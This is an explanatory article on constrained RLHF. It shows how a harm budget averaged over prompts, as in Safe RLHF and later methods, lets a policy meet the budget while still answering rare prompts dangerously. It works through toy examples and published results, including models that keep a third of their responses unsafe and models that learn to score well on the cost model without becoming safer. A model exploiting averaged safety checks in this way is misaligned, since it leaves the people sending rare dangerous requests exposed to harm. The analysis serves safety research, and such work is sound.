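# Harm budgets averaged over prompts, and severe harm on rare inputs

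## What does a cost budget averaged over prompts require?

A cost budget is a ceiling on the average harm of a language model's answers. Developers can impose one late in training, when they push a model to be as helpful as possible and want to limit the harm this brings. A second model scores each answer for harm, and training raises helpfulness while requiring the mean score to stay at or below the ceiling. Most work in this line builds on *Safe RLHF*, by Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), who tried the method on a model of 7 billion parameters. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the *Safe RLHF* formula as "the standard constrained RLHF objective", and tests it on a model a hundred times smaller, with a cost model that Dai and colleagues released.

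A model can meet a budget averaged over prompts even if it gives dangerous answers to some of them, because very safe answers to others can bring the average down.

### Policy, reward and reference

The prompt x is the user's text, and the response y is the model's answer. During training, prompts come from a fixed collection, and the prompt distribution D gives the frequency of each one. The policy π is the language model. It assigns a probability to every possible response to each prompt, so the same prompt can produce different responses when it is repeated.

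The reward model R(x, y) stands in for human judgements of helpfulness. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the more helpful one, and the reward model learns scores that predict their picks. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts any difference into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. The reward therefore has no natural zero. This doesn't matter when the aim is only to increase the reward, but a budget needs a zero to count from.

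Before any of this, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and keep a frozen copy of the result as the reference policy, π_ref. (In repeated rounds of training, Dai and colleagues use the model from the previous round instead.) Training reduces the reward by β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. Peng, Guo and colleagues explain in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) that this KL penalty keeps training from over-optimising the reward model, which may be inaccurate. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

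Reinforcement learning treats such a task as a Markov decision process in which the text so far is the state, the next token (a word or a piece of one) is the action, and the reward arrives when the response ends. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a threshold, and allows only policies for which the expected total of each cost is within its threshold. So the expectation was already part of the framework that Dai and colleagues borrowed.

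### Where the zero comes from

Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full and well-organised reply is more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers judge the two qualities separately. The workers first labelled each question-and-answer pair as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories, including hate speech and child abuse. Then they ranked responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

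The cost model C(x, y) learns from both the labels and the harmlessness rankings. For a pair of responses, its training loss is

−log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · C(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · C(x, y₂))

Here y₁ is the response that annotators ranked as more harmful, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The comparison term shrinks when the more harmful response gets the higher score. The label terms shrink when unsafe responses score above zero and safe ones score below it. Dai and colleagues justify the label terms by imagining a response y₀ with cost 0, on the border between safe and unsafe. Labeling a response unsafe is then the same as ranking it more harmful than y₀, which has probability σ(C(x, y)) under the model.

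A cost of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of an "unsafe" verdict, a cost of 2 to about 88%, and a cost of 5 to more than 99%. A high cost reflects both the predicted probability that annotators would object and how often they ranked similar responses as worse than others. Nobody asked the annotators to estimate how many people a response could hurt or how much money it could cause people to lose. Averaging nevertheless adds and subtracts these scores as if they were amounts of harm.

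The safe and unsafe labels also put scores from different prompts on a common scale, which averaging requires and comparisons alone can't provide. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that equivalent preference models can differ by a shift that depends on the prompt. Raising or lowering all the scores on one prompt by the same amount leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged. With comparisons alone, the mean of a 3 on one prompt and a 3 on another would therefore have no definite meaning. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the policy's improvement over the reference policy on the same prompts, so that any such shift cancels out.

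How well zero separates safe responses from unsafe ones has to be measured. Dai and colleagues trained three cost models in successive rounds. On test data, the models agreed with the annotators' harmlessness ranking in 74% to 76% of cases, and with their safe or unsafe label in 96%, 85% and 86%. In the later two rounds, the models therefore put about one response in seven on the wrong side of zero.

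Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, attribute the cost model's errors to its training loss. Because k responses to a prompt give k safety labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, the ranking can outweigh the labels and push the less safe of two harmless answers above zero, where it counts as unsafe. In their worked example, about five responses are enough. But the example holds the safer answer's score fixed at −0.9. If that score can fall too, both answers can score below zero in the right order, and the only obstacle is a mild penalty on large scores that Dai and colleagues added from the second round on. The actual misjudgements that Pandit and colleagues collected are harder to dismiss. In one, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, the answer suggests calling a locksmith or waiting, and the Safe RLHF cost model scores that answer as unsafe, at 0.80.

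### From every response to the mean

Dai and colleagues begin with a strict version of the goal:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x in D and every response y that π can give

E stands for the expected value, that is, the average. This is a per-response constraint: no prompt may ever receive an answer on the unsafe side of zero. The authors remark that guaranteeing this for all potential responses is not straightforward with reinforcement learning, and replace it with what they call a surrogate:

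maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

The rest of the subject depends on replacing the strict constraint with one on the mean, and there are practical reasons for doing so. A language model gives some probability, often a tiny one, to practically any string of tokens, so the strict constraint, taken literally, fails if even one string scores above zero. Peng and colleagues, who object to the surrogate, concede that finding a policy that meets the strict constraint is "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)". It would require searching an enormous space of responses under a cost function that has no explicit form. Pandit and colleagues also keep their constraint in expectation, and argue that enforcing it on each sample would lead to brittle optimisation of the worst violation. A mean is much easier to work with because training can estimate it from samples, and it has the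 same mathematical form as the reward that training maximises.

The sign of d needs some care. Moving it to the other side gives E[C(x, y)] ≤ −d, so the cost budget is b = −d and the averaged constraint reads

E[C(x, y)] ≤ b

A larger d makes the budget stricter. Dai and colleagues set b at 0 in their first round and at −3 in the two later ones. Other papers write the same condition with different symbols. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) uses C_limit for the ceiling, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses τ. Pandit and colleagues use d for the ceiling, so raising d loosens their constraint but tightens the one in Safe RLHF.

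With a budget of 0, every policy that meets the strict constraint also meets the averaged one, but the reverse does not hold. Peng and colleagues therefore describe the average as a relaxation. With a negative budget, meeting the strict constraint no longer guarantees meeting the averaged one. A policy whose every response scores −1 meets the strict constraint but fails a budget of −3, which a policy with some unsafe answers might pass.

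Dai and colleagues introduce d to control the probability of harmful responses, but it does so only indirectly. The constraint limits the mean score, and the same mean can result from many unsafe responses or from few, depending on how the scores are distributed.

### Two averages under one symbol

The single E in the constraint covers two averages, one inside the other, which Huang and colleagues write out separately. The inner average, c(x), is the average cost of the policy's responses when it answers one prompt x many times. The outer average is the average of c(x) over all the prompts in D, weighted by how often each prompt occurs there. The constraint limits only the outer average.

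Averaging over responses can hide unsafe answers to a prompt. If nine out of ten answers score −4 and the tenth scores +6, then c(x) = −3, which is below zero, but one user in ten still gets an unsafe answer. Averaging over prompts also hides which prompts the unsafe answers belong to. Averaging only over responses gives a per-prompt threshold, which requires c(x) to stay below a stated value for each x. Removing both averages brings back the strict constraint on every response.

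Published results seldom separate variation among responses to the same prompt from variation between prompts. Liu and colleagues drew 2,000 prompts from a safety dataset, generated five responses to each, and reported the mean and spread of the cost. Their preferred model scored −0.58, plus or minus 16.70, and so met the budget of 0. They attribute the large variance partly to an objective based on expected cost that gives little weight to variance. Because the result pools all 10,000 responses, it could come from a model that gives a mixture of good and bad answers to every prompt, or from one that is reliably safe on most prompts and reliably unsafe on the rest.

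Training pools costs in the same way. Dai and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt, far too few to estimate c(x) for any one prompt. Their method doesn't need this estimate because it tracks a running mean of cost over all the policy's recent responses.

How rare a prompt is depends on which prompts D contains. Dai and colleagues took theirs mainly from safety datasets, where dangerous requests are far more common than in ordinary use. A limit on mean cost that is met on the training prompts may therefore be exceeded on the prompts users send, and Chittepu and colleagues warn of this kind of mismatch for their own method.

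### A price on cost

To train under the constraint, Dai and colleagues use a Lagrangian, a standard device for folding a constraint into the objective. Apart from the KL penalty, the policy then tries to maximise

E[R(x, y)] − λ · (E[C(x, y)] − b)

while training adjusts the multiplier λ, which is never negative. One can read λ as a price: each unit of cost takes λ units off the reward. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a full one with reward 3 and cost +2, and a guarded one with reward 1 and cost −2. Choosing the full answer gains 2 in reward and adds 4 in cost. At any price below 0.5 the full answer is the better deal, and above 0.5 the guarded one is.

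The KL penalty softens this choice, so raising λ makes the full answer rarer but never removes it. Liu and colleagues show that, for a fixed λ, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often and β is 1, the full answer comes up 73% of the time at λ = 0.25 and 12% of the time at λ = 1.

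The price itself moves with the running mean of the cost. After each step, the update in Safe RLHF is

ln λ(new) = ln λ + α · λ · (mean cost − b)

where α is a small step size. If the mean cost is above the budget, λ rises, and the next update of the policy weighs harm more heavily. If the mean is below the budget, λ falls and helpfulness gets more room. With the first round's settings (λ starting at 1, α = 0.01), a mean cost 5 points over budget lifts λ to about 1.05 in one step. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero. The more usual practice, according to *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), is to move λ directly by the size of the violation and cut it off at zero. None of this is peculiar to language models: the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rule for safe reinforcement learning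 in general.

Dai and colleagues divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, so that a high λ shifts weight from reward to cost without making the updates larger. They also subtract half of the KL penalty from the reward and add the other half to the cost, so that after the division, the pull towards the reference policy is equally strong at every value of λ.

Chittepu and colleagues work out what value λ should take. They use λ only to choose among the model's outputs, without changing its weights, but the constraint is the same. Raising λ never increases the expected cost of the best policy, and the search for the right λ ends where the expected cost equals the budget, unless the budget is already met at λ = 0. They call λ a "shadow price for harmfulness", after the economist's term for what one more unit of a scarce resource would be worth. If the budget binds, the optimisation uses all of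 it, because a policy with an expected cost below b could still gain reward by using the rest.

Adjusting the weight on cost during training seems to work better than fixing it. When Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, the extreme ones improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and the moderate ones still fell short of Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, which also added new prompts from researchers attacking the model, the share of responses on the evaluation set that human raters found harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This is a large improvement in the average, which is what the method aims to improve. However, the method doesn't formally guarantee even the average, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) tries to provide a probabilistic guarantee.

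Training uses a single λ for all prompts and sets it from the pooled mean. The same λ therefore applies to a question about cooking and a question about poisons, regardless of which one raised the mean.

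## How can a policy meet the budget and still answer rare prompts dangerously?

If a model's response to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its response to another has a cost of +5, the average is −2.5. The model meets a budget of 0, although everyone who sends the second prompt gets an unsafe answer. Peng and colleagues use this case to explain what they call "safety compensation", in which the negative costs of safe answers offset the positive costs of unsafe ones. The second answer's cost could rise to +10 without the average exceeding the budget, or to +20 if the first answer became safer still, at −20.

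### How many dangerous answers fit under a budget

The same sum works for any number of prompts. Suppose that every safe answer costs −m, every dangerous one costs +M, and a share p of prompts get the dangerous kind. The average cost is then pM − (1 − p)m. Requiring this to be at most b and solving for p gives

p ≤ (b + m)/(M + m)

A measured value gives some idea of m. Peng and colleagues found a mean cost of −12.50 for a 7-billion-parameter model that Dai and colleagues had trained with Safe RLHF. That mean includes the model's unsafe answers, so its safe answers alone must have scored lower on average, and m = 12.5 is a cautious choice. M = 20 is only an illustration. With these values, up to 38% of prompts can get a dangerous answer under a budget of 0, and up to 29% under a budget of −3, the stricter of the two that Dai and colleagues used. Other values of m give quite different limits:

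| Cost of each safe answer | Largest dangerous share, b = 0 | Largest dangerous share, b = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5% | budget out of reach |
| −5 | 20% | 8% |
| −12.5 | 38% | 29% |
| −20 | 50% | 43% |

Answers that score −5 and −20 on the cost model's scale are both clearly safe, each with a less than 1% chance of an "unsafe" verdict. But under a budget of 0, moving every safe answer from −5 to −20 raises the permitted share of dangerous answers from 20% to 50%. Training can therefore create a lot of slack in the budget by lowering the scores of answers that are already harmless, with almost no gain in safety on those prompts.

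The limit still holds when costs take many values, as real costs do. If no response costs less than −m, the share of responses that cost M or more is at most (b + m)/(M + m). This follows from applying Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be large, to C + m. Theoretical work often assumes a floor of this kind. For example, *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) assumes that costs lie between −C_max and C_max. Under a budget of 0, half of all prompts could then get answers with the highest possible cost if the other half got answers with the lowest.

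When prompts are this rare, the budget sets no practical limit on the cost of an answer. Suppose the budget is −3 and a policy always gives an answer of cost 20 to one prompt in a thousand. The policy still meets the budget if its other answers average −3.023 instead of −3. If the dangerous answers are on 1% of prompts, with m = 12.5 and a budget of 0, each could cost as much as 1,237.5 before the average exceeded the budget. That is more than 70 times the spread of costs that Liu and colleagues reported.

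### Costs that cannot go below zero

Very safe answers can offset dangerous ones only if costs can be negative, so an obvious fix is to stop giving credit for extra safety. If a safe answer has a cost of 0, m disappears and the limit becomes p ≤ b/M. But most of the harm can still fall on a few prompts.

Suppose a harmful response has a cost of 1 and any other response has a cost of 0, so that the expected cost is the probability of harm, and the budget is 1%. A policy that responds harmfully to every prompt 1% of the time meets this budget. So does a policy that always responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and never to the rest. Someone looking for harmful help would need about a hundred attempts on average with the first policy, but only one with the second if they knew a prompt that it always answers harmfully.

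When harm is scored by severity, the budget allows more severe harm on rarer prompts. A budget of 0.01 permits a harm score of 1 on one prompt in a hundred, 10 on one in a thousand, or 100 on one in ten thousand.

Any budget above zero leaves some room for dangerous answers to rare prompts. A budget of exactly zero leaves none if harm scores are never negative, because such scores can average zero only if they are all zero. Peng and colleagues rely on this step when they prove that a limit of zero on the average rectified cost (the cost with negative values replaced by zero) is equivalent to the strict limit on every response.

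### What the best policy does with the room

These sums show only which policies a budget permits. A policy that refuses every dangerous request may also meet the budget, so whether training would produce a dangerous policy depends on which permitted policy has the highest reward after the KL penalty.

With λ fixed, the training objective is an average over prompts, and each prompt's term depends only on the policy's responses to that prompt. Chittepu and colleagues use this fact to split the problem into a separate one for each prompt. On a single prompt, it pays to move probability towards a response as long as its reward, minus λ times its cost, outweighs the growing KL penalty. No further move helps once

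ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = (R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/β + k(x)

where k(x) is the same for every response to the prompt. Taking exponentials, and choosing k(x) so that the probabilities sum to one, gives the rule of Liu and colleagues for a fixed λ:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/β)

Huang and colleagues obtain the same formula with a safety score in place of the cost, and show that with the right λ it also solves the original budget-constrained problem. Their proof assumes that some policy has an average cost strictly below the budget. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) consider this assumption easy to satisfy in practice, because a policy that refuses anything potentially unsafe satisfies it.

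To see what a single price for all prompts does, compare a harmful answer with a refusal of the same prompt. Write ΔR for the extra reward of the harmful answer and ΔC for its extra cost. The odds of the harmful answer against the refusal are then

(odds under π_ref) × exp((ΔR − λΔC)/β)

The policy still gives harmful answers where the reward they add, ΔR, is larger than the harm they add weighted by λ, or λΔC. When β is small, it gives the harmful answer to a prompt either almost always or almost never. The best policy is then roughly the one that allows the harmful answers with the most added reward per unit of harm first, and continues down the list until the budget runs out.

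Safe answers to other prompts affect this comparison through λ. Wachi and colleagues derive an upper limit on the exact λ from any policy that stays below the budget, such as one that refuses everything. The limit is the reward lost by switching from the best policy to this one (counting the KL penalty), divided by the distance between its average cost and the budget. Suppose refusing everything would lose 5 points of reward and bring the average cost to −12.5. Under a budget of 0, λ can then be at most 5/12.5 = 0.4, so a harmful answer that costs 10 more than a refusal needs at most just over 4 points of extra reward to be preferred. If refusing everything brought the average only to −2.5, the limit on λ would be 2, and the same answer might need 20 points of extra reward. Giving refusals a lower cost therefore lowers the limit on λ, which can reduce the extra reward a harmful answer needs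 on every prompt.

### A common prompt and a rare one

An example with two prompts and β = 1 shows how this can happen. The common prompt makes up 99% of the distribution and the rare one 1%. Each prompt has two possible responses, a refusal and a harmful answer, and the reference policy gives them equally often. Both refusals have reward 0 and cost 0. The harmful answer to the common prompt has reward 1 and cost 2, and the harmful answer to the rare prompt has reward 6 and cost 4.

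At λ = 1, the harmful answer to the common prompt has a net value of 1 − 2 = −1. Its odds against the refusal are e⁻¹, which is a probability of 27%. On the rare prompt the net value is 6 − 4 = 2, the odds are e², and the probability is 88%. The average cost is

0.99 × 0.27 × 2 + 0.01 × 0.88 × 4 ≈ 0.568

The rare prompt accounts for only 0.035 of the policy's average harm, about 6%. If the budget is 0.568, this policy meets it exactly and is the best one available.

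Each budget has its own λ. The table gives the best policy for several of them:

| λ | Budget that leads to it | Harmful answer, common prompt | Harmful answer, rare prompt | Part of the average cost from the rare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.487 or more | 73% | 99.8% | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 1.029 | 50% | 98% | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.568 | 27% | 88% | 0.035 |
| 1.5 | 0.256 | 12% | 50% | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 5% | 12% | 0.005 |

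A tighter budget makes the answers to both prompts safer, but those to the common prompt improve first. Cutting the budget from 1.487 to 0.568 removes more than half of the harmful answers to the common prompt and about one in eight of those to the rare one. The budget has to fall from 0.568 by more than half before the rare prompt has only a 50% chance of a harmful answer.

Wachi and colleagues prove that two steps produce the same policy. The first step maximises reward alone, and the second multiplies each probability by exp(−λC/β) and rescales. In the example, the first step multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by 2.7 on the common prompt and by 403 on the rare one. At λ = 1, the second step divides them by 7.4 and by 55. The rare prompt gets the larger correction because its harmful answer has a higher C, but the correction is too small to cancel the effect of the reward.

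No cost in this example is below zero, so a budget of 0 would rule out both harmful answers. Subtracting 1 from all four costs makes refusals cost −1 and the harmful answers cost +1 and +3. For a given λ, the policy stays the same because it depends only on cost differences within a prompt. But the average cost falls by 1, so a budget of 0 becomes easy to meet. The exact λ under that budget is about 0.53, which gives the harmful answer to the rare prompt a probability of 98%.

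How far this example applies to a real model depends on the reward and cost of the harmful answer to the rare prompt. That answer remains likely because it gets 1.5 points of reward per unit of cost, against 0.5 for the harmful answer to the common prompt. If its reward were 2 instead of 6, its probability at λ = 1 would be 12%, lower than that of the harmful answer to the common prompt. With a reward of 6 and a cost of 20, its probability would be less than one in a million. A penalty on cost can therefore limit severe harm quite well if the cost model gives severe harm a much higher score. The cost models probably don't do this reliably, because their training labels don't record the amount of damage.

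The example also assumes that the reference policy gives the harmful answer half the time. If the reference policy gave that answer to the rare prompt only once in a million tries, the KL penalty would keep the answer's probability at λ = 1 to about 7 in a million. This protection weakens quickly as β falls. At β = 0.1, which Huang and colleagues use in some experiments, the same answer would have a probability of 99.8% on the example's reward scale.

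### What rarity changes

A prompt's frequency doesn't appear in the formula for its responses. Frequency multiplies both the reward and the harm that a harmful answer adds to the averages, so it cancels when the two are compared. If the rare prompt in the example came up once in a million times instead of once in a hundred, the harmful answer would still have a probability of 88% at λ = 1. The optimal policy places harm wherever the reward per unit of harm is high, whether the prompt is rare or common.

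A common prompt with a high share of harmful answers raises the average cost a lot, which pushes λ up and makes those answers less likely. A rare prompt has little effect on λ. Chittepu and colleagues find the exact λ by minimising a function whose slope is the budget minus the average cost, and each prompt contributes to that average in proportion to its frequency. In the example, removing the rare prompt while keeping the budget at 0.568 lowers λ from 1 to 0.96. If the rare prompt had a frequency of one in ten thousand, removing it would change λ by less than 0.001.

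The exception is a budget so tight that the rare prompt alone would fill it. In the example with β = 0.1 and a budget of 0.02, the policy almost never gives the harmful answer to the common prompt, so nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the rare one. The rare prompt therefore almost entirely determines the exact λ, which is 1.5. But even with this budget, which is very small given that one harmful answer has a cost of 4, the policy still gives the harmful answer to the rare prompt half the time.

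The experiments on estimating λ are consistent with this. Huang and colleagues computed λ from up to 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each, and found that the estimate settles at around 600 prompts when the required safety improvement is reasonably large. A sample of 600 has only a 6% chance of including a prompt with a frequency of one in ten thousand, and even the 2,000 prompts that Chittepu and colleagues used have only an 18% chance. An estimate that settles with so few prompts can't depend much on such rare ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that users of their method should worry more about the number of responses per prompt than about the number of prompts, since the estimate of λ tends to be too high with fewer than about 100 responses. This is sensible advice for estimating λ, but someone looking for rare dangerous prompts would need to worry more about the number of prompts.

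To add a safety margin, Chittepu and colleagues resample their 2,000 prompts 10,000 times, compute λ for each resample, and use a value near the top of the resulting range. This guards against some of the chance variation in the sample and penalizes harm more on every prompt. But resampling can't bring in a prompt that the original 2,000 lacked. They also prove that the estimate approaches the exact λ as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. This doesn't help much with rare prompts, because the exact λ in the example above still left the harmful answer at 88%.

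Rare prompts also have little effect on training. Peng and colleagues train on batches of 128 prompts, with one response to each. A prompt with a frequency of one in ten thousand appears about once in 78 batches. If its response has a cost of 20 where a safe one would have a cost of −12.5, the batch mean rises by 0.25. Under the update rule of Safe RLHF, with its first-round settings and λ near 1, that raises λ by at most about 0.25%, and by less if training tracks a running mean over many batches. The policy itself gets a direct correction on this prompt only about once every 78 batches.

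The closed form describes a perfect optimiser that can set the responses to each prompt separately. A neural network can't do that because all prompts share the same weights, so what it learns on one prompt carries over to others. A model that has learned to refuse many requests for weapons may also refuse an unusual one not seen in training, which would make its answers safer than the formula predicts. But a model may also treat a dangerous request as another harmless question and answer it in full. The mathematics doesn't determine which happens more often, so one has to test trained models.

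A "rare prompt" usually means a rare kind of request, not a rare string of words. Peng and colleagues remove duplicate prompts from their training data, so each remaining prompt occurs once. But some kinds of request have thousands of examples in such a collection, while others have one or none. A kind with no examples has zero weight in the average, so the constraint doesn't limit the answers to it.

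### When the average is already below the budget

So far the budget has been tight enough to put some price on harm. If the policy that maximises reward alone, apart from the KL penalty, already has an average cost within the budget, the exact λ is zero. The formula then becomes

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

and the cost has dropped out of it, on every prompt.

Suppose the common prompt in the example is instead a question about cooking, to which both possible answers cost −5, and the rare prompt is unchanged. With λ = 0, the average cost is −4.91, which is within a budget of −3, and the policy gives the harmful answer to the rare prompt with a probability of 99.8%. If that answer cost 100 instead of 4, the average would be −3.95, so the budget would still not bind and the probability would not change. Only the KL penalty restrains the policy here, and it prevents harm only to the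 extent that the reference policy already avoided it.

Peng and colleagues describe how this can happen during training. Once the average is within the budget, the algorithm may count the safety constraint as met and optimize mainly for helpfulness, even though the model still gives unsafe answers. They also ran experiments to test whether this happens.

Chittepu and colleagues show that a harm budget can sound strict and still have no effect, because the model already meets it. They took a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, drew 20 responses to each prompt, and kept the one with the highest reward minus λ times its cost. With budgets of −2 and −3, the calculated λ was zero, so they selected responses by reward alone, and the mean cost was −3.503, already below both budgets. A budget of −3.5 gave a λ of 0.066, and a budget of −4 gave 0.605. At −4.5, λ jumped to 17.373, and no λ could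 meet a budget of −5. These results come from filtering the outputs of a frozen model, and a trained policy might respond differently.

When the average cost stays below the budget during training, the logarithmic update in Safe RLHF moves λ toward zero more and more slowly, without ever reaching it. With the first-round settings and an average cost that stays 5 points below the budget, λ falls to about 0.17 after 100 steps and 0.02 after 1,000. A short training run may therefore still penalize harm somewhat under these conditions.

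Developers can also set a floor on λ. When Peng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with Safe RLHF for comparison, they kept λ between 1 and 80. With a floor of 1, each unit of cost subtracts at least one unit from the reward, even when the average cost is far below the budget. In the cooking example, this floor lowers the probability of the harmful answer from 99.8% to 88%. If that answer had a cost of 100, the floor would reduce its probability to almost zero.

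## Do trained models meet the average while staying unsafe on some prompts?

The small models that researchers have tested do. Peng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Safe RLHF on prompts where its average cost was already within the budget, and unsafe responses remained common. They also scored responses from two finished Safe RLHF models. Both models had an average cost far below zero, but 9% of responses from the 7-billion-parameter model and 23% from the 3-billion-parameter model were scored as unsafe.

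### Training when the average is already within budget

The experiment starts from Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Dai and colleagues had also started from it, partly because it produces both harmless and harmful responses, sometimes to the same prompt.

Peng and colleagues chose three sets of training prompts based on how Alpaca-7B scored on them before any safety training. Its mean cost was above 0 on one set, close to 0 on another and below 0 on the third. They trained on each set five times, always with a budget of 0 but with different random seeds, and recorded the mean cost and the number of unsafe responses in every batch of 128.

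The averaged constraint had little effect where the mean was within budget from the start. This is consistent with a constraint that works only on the mean, since one that worked on unsafe responses directly should have reduced their number on all three sets. Peng and colleagues conclude that a constraint on expected cost can't make a model safer once the model meets it in expectation. They report that about a third of the responses in each batch, roughly 43 out of 128, were still unsafe in the last steps of training, though their text gives only this one rough figure for all three sets.

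A budget of 0 easily allows this. If the unsafe third averages +8, the other responses only have to average −4.

Peng and colleagues first posted the paper in October 2024 and revised it in February 2025. In the early text, they called the effect "safety interference" and claimed that the number of unsafe responses rose during training. They attributed this to the shift towards helpfulness once the average is within budget, which they called a "safety delusion". In the later appendix, they report only that about a third of each batch stayed unsafe, which is enough to show that a model can meet the average and remain unsafe on many prompts.

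In their example, a model gave fairly safe answers to questions about crime. But when asked about posting videos of pranks on the police to YouTube, it failed to warn that they could harm society and might be illegal.

The three sets differ in their prompts as well as in their starting averages, so the unsafe responses on the third set might have been harder to remove. But in the paper, training with the rectified cost, which gives no credit for extra safety, left only a few unsafe responses per batch. Most of them could therefore be removed, and the averaged constraint was probably part of the reason they remained. How much it contributed is less clear, because the two methods may have had different settings. Peng and colleagues list both methods' settings for the runs on the 3-billion-parameter model, where the rectified method had a learning rate 2.5 times as high and scaled the reward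 down to a twentieth.

### Mean cost and unsafe responses in finished models

Peng and colleagues tested the finished models by generating one response to each test prompt in PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset from the Safe RLHF project. They scored each response with Dai and colleagues' cost model and counted it as safe if its cost was at most 0. They also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge responses to 100 of these prompts and to 418 prompts from other safety datasets. The table gives the figures from the February 2025 version of their paper for the starting models and for two methods that constrain expected cost. SACPO is Wachi and colleagues' stepwise method.

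| Starting model | Safety training | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o, 100 test prompts | Safe, by GPT-4o, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | +6.24 | 43.99% | 48.0% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 81.0% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 69.0% | 59.50% |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | +7.51 | 41.59% | 37.0% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 73.0% | 45.91% |
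| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +4.12 | 53.73% | 35.0% | 24.95% |

Safe RLHF made both models much safer, and their mean costs were comfortably within budget, but some responses were still unsafe. On Alpaca-7B, 9.42% of responses were unsafe, and the cost of each could have been 133 points higher before the mean reached 0. On Llama3.2-3B, 23.26% were unsafe, and the margin was about 30 points each.

These means are surprisingly low for a budget of 0. If the budget binds, the best policy uses all of it, so a mean of −12.50 suggests that training stopped well short of that policy or that the test prompts were easier than the training prompts. The unsafe responses in the table therefore occurred without the whole budget being used, and the mean did not reveal them.

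In the Llama run, nearly a quarter of the responses were unsafe even though λ, the weight on the harm penalty, had a floor of 1, so a vanishing penalty can't explain them. Some harmful answers may have earned enough reward to outweigh the penalty, or one pass through the training prompts may have been too little to remove them. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

Peng and colleagues say that offsetting also leaves some responses "overly restrictive" while others stay unsafe. Under Safe RLHF, the mean helpfulness reward fell by 0.71 on Alpaca-7B and by 1.20 on Llama3.2-3B. This drop is weak evidence of needless caution because most of the test prompts concern safety, and refusing a dangerous request lowers the reward even when refusing is right.

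There is better evidence that answers to individual prompts can get worse while the average improves. GPT-4o, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared each model's answers after Safe RLHF with those of its starting model. It preferred the starting model's answer on 8.72% of prompts for Alpaca-7B and on 23.06% for Llama3.2-3B, even though Llama3.2-3B improved overall. Some of these preferences must come from noise in GPT-4o's judgments, or from answers that became less helpful without becoming less safe.

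### Why SACPO missed the budget

The SACPO version of Llama3.2-3B had a mean cost of +4.12, which exceeds a budget of 0, so a check on the mean would have caught it. Its safe responses did not offset its many unsafe ones enough to meet that budget.

SACPO first trains the model on pairs of responses ranked for helpfulness and then on pairs ranked for harmlessness, or the other way round. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response without a separate reward or cost model. The two steps produce the best policy under the budget only if λ is set correctly. The developer has to choose λ before training, and training does not adjust it when the mean cost is too high, so the trained model can exceed the average budget.

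Wachi and colleagues left out these updates on purpose, arguing that measuring a language model's safety during training is noisy and that repeatedly updating λ would make learning slow and unstable. In their own experiments, they tried a wide range of settings on Alpaca-7B. Peng and colleagues ran SACPO on Llama3.2-3B with β = 0.05 and β/λ = 0.0125, which implies λ = 4. This raised the mean reward by 2.90 but reduced the mean cost only from 7.51 to 4.12. A larger λ might have met the budget.

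On Alpaca-7B, SACPO reached a mean of −8.32, but 19% of responses were unsafe. This resembles the Safe RLHF results and shows that the mismatch between mean and safety rate doesn't depend on updating λ during training.

### Do the judges agree?

The cost model that scored the Safe RLHF responses was also used to train the models that wrote them. A model can learn to score better without becoming safer, so these scores may overstate its safety. The column for the 100 shared test prompts gives a rough check. GPT-4o judged 81% of the Alpaca-based Safe RLHF model's responses to those prompts safe, while the cost model judged 91% safe on the full test set. For the Llama-based model, GPT-4o judged 73% safe and the cost model 77%. With only 100 prompts, GPT-4o's percentages could be off by nearly ten points either way.

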